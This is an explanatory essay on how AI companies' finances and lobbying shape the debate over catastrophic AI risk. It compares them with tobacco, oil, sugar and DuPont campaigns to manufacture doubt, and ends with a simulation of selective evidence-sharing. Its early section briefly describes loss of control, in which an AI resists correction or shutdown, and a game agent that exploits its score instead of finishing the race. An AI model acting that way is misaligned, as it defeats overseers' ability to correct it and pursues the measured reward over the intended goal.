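# Industry influence on public debate about catastrophic risks from advanced AI

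## What the dispute is about and who has a stake in it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and their investors take part in a public debate about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments should do to prevent one. They pay for research, publish essays, testify before legislatures, lobby officials and finance election campaigns. Some tell the public that the danger is serious, and others dismiss it. The resulting laws will affect all of their incomes. Critics often compare the AI companies with the tobacco companies that spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking kills.

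Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The concern is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most generally capable at a given time, because dangerous new abilities would probably appear in them first.

One of the main risks is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. This risk stems from what researchers call the control problem, which Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, loosely define as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. The difficulty arises partly because nobody can specify those wants in enough detail to cover every situation and rule out every misreading. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program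 to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race. The mistake was harmless in a game, but the fear is that a system capable of acting in the world and resisting anyone who tried to stop it could make a similar one.

The other main form is misuse for mass harm. Here the system does exactly what its user asks, and the user wants help with something such as making a pathogen or shutting down a power grid.

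These two fears lead to different rules, which would affect companies differently. Fear of misuse leads to limits on who may obtain a capable model. Such limits hurt firms that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone run it) more than firms that sell access through their own servers and can refuse requests. Fear of losing control leads to tests of how the model itself behaves or to limits on training, which would apply to both kinds of firm.

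The dispute over AI concerns present harms as well as possible catastrophe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but researchers who study harms such as bias and discrimination criticized it for overlooking damage the industry was already doing. Bristow and colleagues trace much of this quarrel to disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. One side expects that this will eventually be possible, while the other thinks it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also warn against reducing the argument to two camps, since security specialists, open-source developers, investors and libertarians fit neither.

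### The parties and their stakes

Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI have the most direct interest, because their main business is to train frontier models and sell access to them. A law that required outside tests before release would delay their products, and one that capped the training of larger models would prevent them from building what they have promised investors. But rules could also help a laboratory if its rivals found them harder to meet or if customers trusted a supervised product more.

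Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detailed its finances in a filing with US securities regulators on 2 November 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), the company took in $17 billion from July to September and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. At that rate, covering the commitments would take all of its revenue for about thirteen years. It held roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic can therefore meet these commitments only if sales keep rising steeply or investors keep supplying money, and both depend on a steady run of better models. Growth had already slowed by the time of the filing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s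 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss.

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported that investors worried about a possible regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress and growing public hostility to AI, so people with money in the company treat public opinion and law as financial risks. The founders share those risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six co-founders together hold about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

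OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not yet listed its shares, and its figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put its revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion and the valuation in its current funding round at $1.25 trillion, but cautioned that the two laboratories have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) put its operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. A company losing this much while raising money has little room for a year's delay.

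Large technology firms build the data centres and sell AI inside their other products. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, expect to make capital investments of up to $828 billion in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, while Alphabet may spend as much as $205 billion, Meta $145 billion and SpaceX $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings, equipment and other capital goods than their operations brought in. If training slowed, they would have too little work for their expensive data centres.

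The chip maker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion. It has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A laboratory might benefit from a strict rule that hurt its competitors more, but a limit on the total amount of computing would reduce Nvidia's sales regardless of which laboratory did best.

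These companies own and supply one another, which makes it hard to sort them into sides. Anthropic's commitments include about $161 billion related to equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic, and Amazon owns close to 11 per cent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) valued those stakes at about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offer price. Google thus competes with Anthropic for customers but also gains from its growth, as a supplier of computing and a shareholder, whatever Anthropic says about danger.

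Venture capital firms buy early shares in many young companies. A fixed compliance cost that is trivial for a trillion-dollar laboratory could bankrupt a start-up, so these investors have reason to oppose rules that a large laboratory might accept. Some also hold stakes in the large laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the best-known firms, is an investor in OpenAI.

Academic scientists have less money at stake, but they compete for grants, public attention and access to models that only companies own, and many of their students go on to work for those companies. They also gain standing when officials turn their attention to the harm they study, whether that is extinction or biased hiring software. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on present-day harms complain that catastrophic risk takes funding and attention away from them, though others dispute whether any such imbalance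 exists. They also report that some researchers suffered professionally for raising concerns about algorithmic harm, and that companies that now invest heavily in AI safety were often responsible.

Safety advocates work largely for non-profits that depend on donors, many of whom made their fortunes in technology. These non-profits grow when the public is worried, and some of their income may come to depend on the industry's success. Anthropic's third-quarter results included a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches charitable donations, and if part of that money reaches safety groups, they will have an interest in the company's share price. News organisations gain readers from frightening stories.

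Governments would have to deal with a catastrophe, but they also want the growth, tax revenue and military strength that AI might bring. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a public-radio report from June 2026, pointed out that the industry accounts for most of the recent gains in the US stock market and a sizeable part of US economic growth. A government that restrained the laboratories would therefore risk reducing the value of its voters' savings.

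### One industry, opposite messages

AI companies have a financial reason to play down the technology's dangers, but only some do. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a category error, because a program has no goals of its own. Anthropic has taken the opposite position and asked for more regulation, and leaders of several laboratories have recently called for a slowdown. OpenAI's position has shifted since 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous.

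Companies can benefit from doubt about a danger because legislators who think it imaginary will not impose costs to prevent it. They can also benefit from alarm, though less obviously. Bristow and colleagues list several ways: talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits; it gives executives a role alongside the officials who write the rules; it may lead to paperwork that only large companies can afford; and it draws attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. How much any company has gained in these ways is a separate question. Bristow and colleagues state the benefit to companies as a fact on one page and list it among disputed questions on another.

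Either message can be profitable, so an observer cannot predict from a company's finances which one it will choose. Conviction probably accounts for part of the difference. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and the WUWM report described the two companies as divided by ideology as well as by competition for money, staff and customers. Employees and investors are also more likely to choose a company whose message about AI's dangers matches their own view. After a few years, the beliefs held inside each company match its financial interests, and an outsider can no longer easily tell which came first. Donors connected with the two companies also finance opposing campaign groups in elections.

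### Persuasion, lobbying and capture

Some influence is proper. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make laboratories submit frontier models to outside testers before release. A laboratory may lawfully publish an article for or against the bill, as any citizen may, and readers can see who is speaking. If it pays staff to put the same case directly to legislators, it is lobbying, which is also legal, and US law makes companies report what they spend on it. Issue One, a non-profit that studies money in politics, found from federal reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, an amount that Nvidia alone earns in under two hours at its latest rate of profit.

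Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It would have happened in this case if the final law let each laboratory pick a friendly tester, or if the testing agency went easy on companies where its staff hoped to work later. It would also have happened if the law set fees that did nothing for safety and that only the three largest laboratories could afford. Capture can therefore produce strict rules as well as weak ones, and a company's support for a regulation does not prove that the regulation is sound. Successful lobbying does not prove capture either, because a laboratory may win a sensible rule that also benefits the public.

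Epistemic capture means industry influence over what researchers, journalists and officials study, hear and believe. It acts earlier than other forms of capture and requires no bargain. Even honest officials who draft a testing bill only to protect the public are likely to see the problem much as the laboratories do if the laboratories own the models, employ most of the people who understand them and choose which results to publish. This influence doesn't appear on disclosure forms, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary consultation, because the laboratories know more about their models than anyone else and legislatures should consult them. To show epistemic capture, a critic has to show what people would have studied or believed without the industry's influence, which is much harder than adding up lobbying reports.

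### Motive and truth

Every party to the dispute has some reason to say what it says. A speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, so the side with more money is not necessarily wrong. Talk of existential risk could benefit companies even if the risk is real. Bristow and colleagues allow for this when they describe how some critics want safety researchers to admit that such talk benefits companies "regardless of the validity of that concern".

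Motive does affect how much a listener should learn from a bare assertion. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if the danger is real ÷ probability of the statement if it is not)

If a company would deny a danger nine times in ten whether or not it existed, a listener who puts the odds of that danger at 1 to 9 should keep them there after hearing the denial. The denial is equally likely in either case (0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1), so it should neither reassure nor alarm the listener. Concluding that the danger must be real because the company denies it is as large an error as believing the denial. The same arithmetic applies to a company that would sound the alarm whether or not the danger existed.

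Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight, since the speaker would be less likely to make them if they were false. With AI, it is often unclear which statements those are. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. This looks like an admission that a company selling shares would rather avoid, but it might also impress buyers with the power of the product. Companies also have a legal reason to include such a warning, because shareholders can sue under US securities law over a serious risk that a prospectus left out. Because the warning has several possible motives, it is weak evidence about the danger in either direction.

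It makes no difference who paid for an argument or an experiment if outsiders can check the reasoning or repeat the test. They can seldom do so with a model that a laboratory has not released, so readers of those results still have to decide how far to trust the company that reports them.

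## How tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies delayed regulation

AI companies have been compared with tobacco companies, whose conduct is unusually well documented. American courts forced cigarette makers to hand over millions of internal documents, so historians can compare what executives wrote to one another with what they told the public. Smaller collections of company documents survive for the oil and sugar industries and for some chemicals.

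### The cigarette makers

Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1953 a team led by Ernst Wynder reported that cigarette tar produced skin tumours in mice. On 15 December that year, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* recounts that they feared for the survival of their industry and set up a joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

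According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced the tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. Calling for more cancer research made the companies sound responsible, when attacking it would have made them look callous, and they could go on selling cigarettes until the results came in. Because some scientific questions always remain open, they could keep calling for more research indefinitely.

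The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, which reproduces the text, the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. The sponsors, 14 companies and trade associations, said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were harmless. They promised to help pay for research and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

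The cigarette makers chose Clarence Cook Little as scientific director. He was a distinguished geneticist who had once run the country's leading cancer charity. Little thought that heredity explained much of cancer, so he had his own reasons to doubt the case against cigarettes. The associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar companies had created in 1943 to fund research that supported their position. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, point out that Hockett was well placed to teach the cigarette makers what the sugar industry had learned, but that does not show that he did.

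The committee gave grants to university researchers, mostly for work on the general biology of cancer. Much of this work was sound, but it seldom tested whether cigarettes caused the disease. The grants gave the companies respected researchers to cite and gave those researchers a reason not to offend the companies. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the whole programme depended on creating such conflicts, and that the uncertainty it produced held back public health measures.

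Scientists recruited by the companies also publicly disputed evidence that smoking was harmful. In June 1954 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society reported on a study in which volunteers recorded the smoking histories of 187,766 men and the deaths among them. Regular cigarette smokers had a death rate 63 per cent higher than men who had never smoked, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*. Later that year a surgeon on Little's advisory board told the *Washington Post* that he did not believe smoking had "anything whatever to do with lung cancer", according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book by David Lipsky. A smoker who followed the news would have found experts on both sides and no easy way to judge between them.

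A 1969 memo from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson contains the best-known description of the strategy. "Doubt is our product", its author wrote, because doubt was the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind and of establishing a controversy. The author conceded that the company could not claim cigarettes were good for people, since it had no information to support that. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, made the memo famous among general readers. One company's marketing document would prove little alone, but this one matches what the cigarette companies had been doing together since 1953.

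Tobacco companies knew more about nicotine than they admitted. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a committee of the US House of Representatives under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) also reports that when Philip Morris's research on nicotine in rats was not giving the results the company wanted, it ordered the lead scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never publish the work.

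The companies also obstructed officials directly. While the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the risk from second-hand smoke, Philip Morris pursued a political and administrative strategy it called "sand in the gears". Landman and Glantz (2009) found that this strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. The agency then estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

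Tobacco companies offered voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels. A 1989 planning document for a major British-based company shows that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). Companies promoted them anyway because a government that already had an agreement was less likely to pass a law.

The research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until a 1998 legal settlement ordered it and two similar bodies to close, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* In 2006, more than half a century after the meeting at the Plaza, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*.

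### What Exxon forecast

For oil, private knowledge and public claims can be compared numerically. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

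The team then compared the 16 forecasts with the warming that followed, and 10 agreed within the margin of error. When the team counted each graph or table once, even if it contained high, low and central scenarios, 10 of 12 agreed. The paper therefore reports that 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate. On average the scientists had predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, while 18 models from universities and governments had predicted 0.19°C.

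The paper also gives each forecast a skill score, which measures how far it improved on simply assuming that temperatures would stay the same:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no change scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67 per cent and the independent ones 69 per cent. Of the six company forecasts that missed, four predicted too little warming, so the errors do not suggest that the company's scientists exaggerated the danger.

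Exxon's leaders publicly questioned the reliability of climate models. A 1988 internal memo set out a plan to emphasize the uncertainty in the science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's own 1982 forecast implied a temperature difference of 1.3°C between those two levels.

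ExxonMobil denies that it misled people, and its scientists did publish some of these forecasts in the scientific literature, which partly supports its defence. But few voters or shareholders read climate papers, and many more heard the chief executive. Publication also does not change the fact that Raymond and Tillerson described as unknowable something that their own staff had estimated, with a margin of error (21 per cent) not much wider than that of independent scientists (16 per cent).

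### The sugar industry's review

On a smaller scale, the Sugar Research Foundation paid Harvard nutritionists $6,500 (roughly $50,000 in 2016 money) in the 1960s to review the evidence on whether sugar or saturated fat did more to cause heart disease, which scientists disagreed about at the time. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) documents the payment using the foundation's letters. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles and read drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning who had paid for it. According to *In defense of sugar*, the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

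The payment's effect is less clear. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in *Science* in 2018 that the Harvard group already blamed fat, that companies routinely funded nutrition research at the time, and that journals did not yet require authors to disclose it. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, which disputes the case against cholesterol, acknowledges that some historians think the industry exploited an existing academic bias. If they are right, the money did not change anyone's mind. It still helped one side of an ongoing dispute write the summary that other doctors would read. A funder can mislead people just by choosing which sincere researchers to support.

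The foundation did stop work whose results it disliked. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes a rat study that the foundation funded from 1967 to 1971. The foundation ended the funding when early results suggested that sugar raised blood fats and might be linked to bladder cancer, and the results were never published.

### Catalogues of tactics

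Several scholars have tried to list the methods that recur across industries. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) examines the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and a group of climate sceptics around the Marshall Institute, an American think tank. It defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money, and identifies 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unfavourable studies, recruited reputable people, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language such as "junk science", and tried to influence government.

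The tactic depends partly on the audience. Attacks on a study's sample size are aimed at scientists, who can follow them, and newspaper campaigns at the public. Officials may then repeat a claim in good faith. The Marshall Institute gave the White House a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures and left out the data that contradicted this claim. Members of the cabinet praised the report.

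Goldberg and Vandenberg infer that the five shared tactics are the most effective, but their evidence cannot establish this. They picked five groups already known for doing harm and did not compare them with companies that used the same tactics and failed. All five groups might use a tactic because it costs little, not because it works. Goldberg and Vandenberg also warn that honest people use some of the 28 tactics. For example, a health charity may exaggerate or hold a one-sided conference without meaning to deceive anyone.

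Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 publications on eight industries and identified 64 specific methods, which they grouped under five broad strategies. Each industry used at least four of the five strategies.

| Strategy | One example |
|---|---|
| Shape which research gets done and published | Tobacco companies funded work on hormones and "nervous tension" as causes of cancer |
| Shape how people interpret research | Consultants for the beryllium industry reanalysed a study until its link to lung cancer lost statistical significance |
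| Spread favourable messages widely | Coca-Cola created an institute that gave doctors its version of the facts about nutrition |
| Change how governments use evidence | Philip Morris drove the passage of a US law that let companies challenge the science behind official decisions |
| Build trust, or hide who is paying | ExxonMobil helped fund a $225 million energy project at Stanford University and advertised the link |

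Changing how governments use evidence can do more damage than disputing any single study, because it raises the standard that every later study must meet. When research began to show that second-hand smoke was harmful, the tobacco industry campaigned for a rule that regulators should ignore any relative risk below two. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else, so the rule would have dismissed any hazard that less than doubled the rate of disease. Legg and colleagues put the relative risk from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, both below the proposed threshold.

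Such figures sound small, but some arithmetic shows how much the rule would have hidden. If the exposure really does cause the disease, then among exposed people

share of cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

For heart disease this gives 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the heart disease among people who breathed other people's smoke would have come from the smoke, and regulators following the rule would still have done nothing. A threshold of two, which corresponds to a share of one half, makes little sense for an agency trying to protect millions of people, though it might suit a court deciding whether smoke probably caused one person's illness. Caution about small relative risks is reasonable, because hidden differences between groups can produce them, but the industry turned that caution into a cut-off high enough to exempt its own product. It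 failed to get the rule into European law.

In the United States, the Information Quality Act required agencies to set quality standards for the science they relied on and gave outsiders a way to challenge that science. Chemical, food and fossil fuel companies then attacked minor points in many individual studies. Regulators often act on a body of evidence in which no single study is decisive, so a company can weaken the overall case by disputing studies one at a time.

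Chemical companies also demanded whichever kind of evidence was missing. According to the researchers Egilman and Billings, quoted by Legg and colleagues, companies said that proof required animal studies when a substance caused cancer in people but not in animals, and asked for human studies when it caused cancer in animals but the human evidence was incomplete.

### Delay without denial

A company can slow down a law without disputing the science. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes 12 arguments that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is happening, and sorts them into four classes.

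Some speakers shift responsibility to others. The politician Nigel Farage objected to closing Britain's smelters and steel plants because the country produced only 1.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. But the same argument could excuse most of the world's emissions, because they come from sources that can each be described as small.

Some industry groups promote solutions that would change little. The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, has spent tens of millions of dollars advertising "cleaner" fossil fuels.

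A third class of argument emphasizes the downsides of acting. An official of the Massachusetts Petroleum Council warned that people would starve if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow, because tractors would run out of fuel. That is probably true, but hardly any government proposes ending fossil fuel use so abruptly.

The last class amounts to surrender, as when a *New York Times* opinion article called the economic changes needed to stop emissions within five or ten years "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible". Anyone who accepts that claim has no reason to support a strict law, even if they think the problem is serious.

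The researchers drew up the list from their own experience and refined it with legislative testimony and news articles, so it cannot show how common each argument is or how well it works. The paper acknowledges that such arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them sincerely. Climate policy does impose costs, for example, and other countries may take advantage of one that acts alone. For arguments about cost, the paper suggests asking whether the speaker also counts the harm of doing nothing and the benefits of acting. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) adds that supporters of climate action can cause delay too, for instance by insisting on sweeping change and rejecting smaller steps.

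### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and stable gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

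DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first behaved much as the cigarette makers had. It called the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer unproven, asked for more research and helped organise an industry alliance against regulation. In 1975 it also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but further rules looked unlikely after the 1980 election, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes.

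In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 30 per cent. The next year the industry alliance accepted international limits in principle, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production of the main CFCs. DuPont still resisted going further. Three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of DuPont's old promise, and on 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

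The timing suggests that the evidence mattered. Measurements of the ozone hole were harder to dismiss than a calculation, and DuPont had publicly committed to respond to them. But the company could also afford to give way. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and its chemists knew of possible substitutes. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could bring these to market in about five years if regulation created a demand. Without regulation, few customers would have bought them, because they cost several times as much as CFCs.

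James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont came to see regulation as an opportunity. A worldwide phase-out would replace a cheap commodity made by many producers with expensive new chemicals, where DuPont's research gave it an advantage. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, who would have gained at DuPont's expense from a purely American law. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), rejects the popular story that DuPont backed controls because it already had a substitute ready. The two accounts are compatible, because DuPont could support the treaty without a finished product as long as it had reason to expect that it would do well in the market the treaty created.

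### When delay works

A company can profit from delaying regulation even if it expects to lose the argument eventually. If a product earns $1 billion a year, each year without a law is worth $1 billion minus what the company spends on the delay. The company can cause this delay by persuading officials to wait, without convincing anyone that the product is safe. Officials are easiest to persuade where the law lets a product stay on sale until a regulator proves it harmful.

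Delaying regulation seems reasonable when harm is slow and hard to trace. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, and some people who never smoked get it too, so doctors in the 1950s could not prove that cigarettes had caused any one patient's cancer. The evidence came from comparing large groups, which most people find less convincing than a visible injury.

Delay also benefits a few companies and harms many people. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each a year and save 100 million people $20 each a year. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lost. But each company would have reason to spend up to $200 million a year fighting the rule, while no member of the public would have reason to spend more than $20 a year defending it. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The methods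 used to delay regulation also favour the richer side, because sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, as the European Environment Agency notes in its study of second-hand smoke.

Companies delay regulation even longer when only they have the evidence. Regulators who suspected tobacco companies of deception could not prove it while the documents stayed in company files.

The ozone case met several of these conditions. The harm was slow and global, the early evidence came from a model, and a few producers made the profits. A treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, so delay worked there for a while too. Delay then stopped working, partly because of the dramatic measurements and partly because the main producer had something else to sell. A cigarette company in 1954 had no comparable replacement for cigarettes, and an oil company's wealth is largely fuel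 still in the ground.

### The limits of the record

Most of what historians know about these industries comes from companies that lost lawsuits or had documents leaked. Legg and colleagues divided their five strategies into 19 narrower ones and found evidence that the tobacco industry had used all 19, the chemical industry 18 and the gambling industry 10. They attribute much of the difference to litigation, which made internal tobacco and chemical industry documents public but has produced little on gambling. A low count may therefore mean either that an industry used few of these strategies or that its internal documents have not been made public.

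Some of the leading scholars have also taken part in the litigation. The US Department of Justice's *United States’ Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* shows that the government retained Brandt as an expert witness against Philip Morris. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them gave expert input in lawsuits against oil companies. This does not make their findings wrong, and others can check them against documents that are now public. But lawyers looking for evidence of guilt first chose which documents to request.

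The documents also show what the companies intended more clearly than what they achieved. About 40 per cent of American adults smoked in 1964, when the US Surgeon General named smoking a cause of lung cancer. Advertising, habit and nicotine addiction kept that share high, and nobody can say exactly how much lower it would have been without the industry's campaign of doubt.

Finally, a company's tactics alone don't show whether its doubts are correct, and histories of manufactured doubt leave out companies whose doubts proved correct. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration moved to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Sweetener and diet-drink companies attacked the study, bought newspaper advertisements ridiculing the doses and lobbied Congress, which blocked the ban. Later research found that saccharin causes the tumours through a process specific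 to rats, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected human carcinogens.

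## How true but selected evidence misleads policymakers

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) used a computer simulation to study the effect of a campaign like the tobacco industry's, adding or removing a propagandist while leaving everything else unchanged. In the simulation, a propagandist could convince officials of a falsehood using only honest research by independent scientists.

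### The network model

The simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an established treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that the established treatment works half the time. The new one works a little more often, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either a certain amount above one half or the same amount below it. Each scientist starts with a random credence, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely they think the new treatment is to be better.

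In each round, scientists with a credence above one half try the new treatment a fixed number of times, while the rest use the old one and learn nothing new from their own work. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. The rounds end when all the scientists are more than 99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better or when all have stopped using it.

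Policymakers also hold credences and update them, but they run no trials and rely on what some of the scientists tell them. They start out sceptical, with credences below one half. In selective sharing, the propagandist sees every scientist's results but passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked. The cigarette makers' research committee did something similar in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and officials a pamphlet stressing favourable research.

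If the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, a study changes a listener's odds that the higher rate is the true one as follows:

odds after = odds before × [(0.5 + ε) ÷ (0.5 − ε)]^(successes − failures)

Only the surplus of successes over failures matters, so a listener can add up the surpluses from all the studies. But this method is correct only if the listener would have received each study regardless of its result. The simulated policymakers mistakenly apply it to the propagandist's studies too, which don't meet that condition.

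The policymakers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. Adding one made the policymakers nearly certain of the false view under many settings, even though the scientists settled on the true one.

### A worked example

Suppose a protective measure works in 60 per cent of trials, and the rival hypothesis is that it works in 40 per cent. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of the true figure by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Scientists run 100 studies of 10 trials each. By chance, about 17 of these studies will have more failures than successes. Those 17 contain about 47 more failures than successes in total, so they divide the odds by 1.5 to the power 47.

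A propagandist sends all 17 to a policymaker who starts at even odds. The policymaker also reads 20 further studies that nobody has selected, which together contain, on average, 40 more successes than failures. Overall, failures still outnumber successes by seven, so the policymaker ends up giving the truth odds of about 1 to 17, or a probability of 5.5 per cent.

Now suppose the scientists divide the same 1,000 trials into 25 studies of 40. Larger studies are less likely to mislead by chance, so only about two do, and together these contain about seven more failures than successes. If the policymaker also reads five unselected studies of the same size, the propagandist barely affects the policymaker's view.

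| What the policymaker reads | Average surplus of successes | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 studies of 10 trials | +200 | Almost certain |
| 20 unselected studies of 10 trials | +40 | Almost certain |
| The 17 misleading studies and 20 unselected ones | −7 | 5.5 per cent |
| The 2 misleading studies of 40 trials and 5 unselected ones | +33 | Almost certain |

These are averages, and luck matters a lot when the two sides are this evenly matched. In about a third of cases, the policymaker with the 17 misleading studies would still end up favouring the truth.

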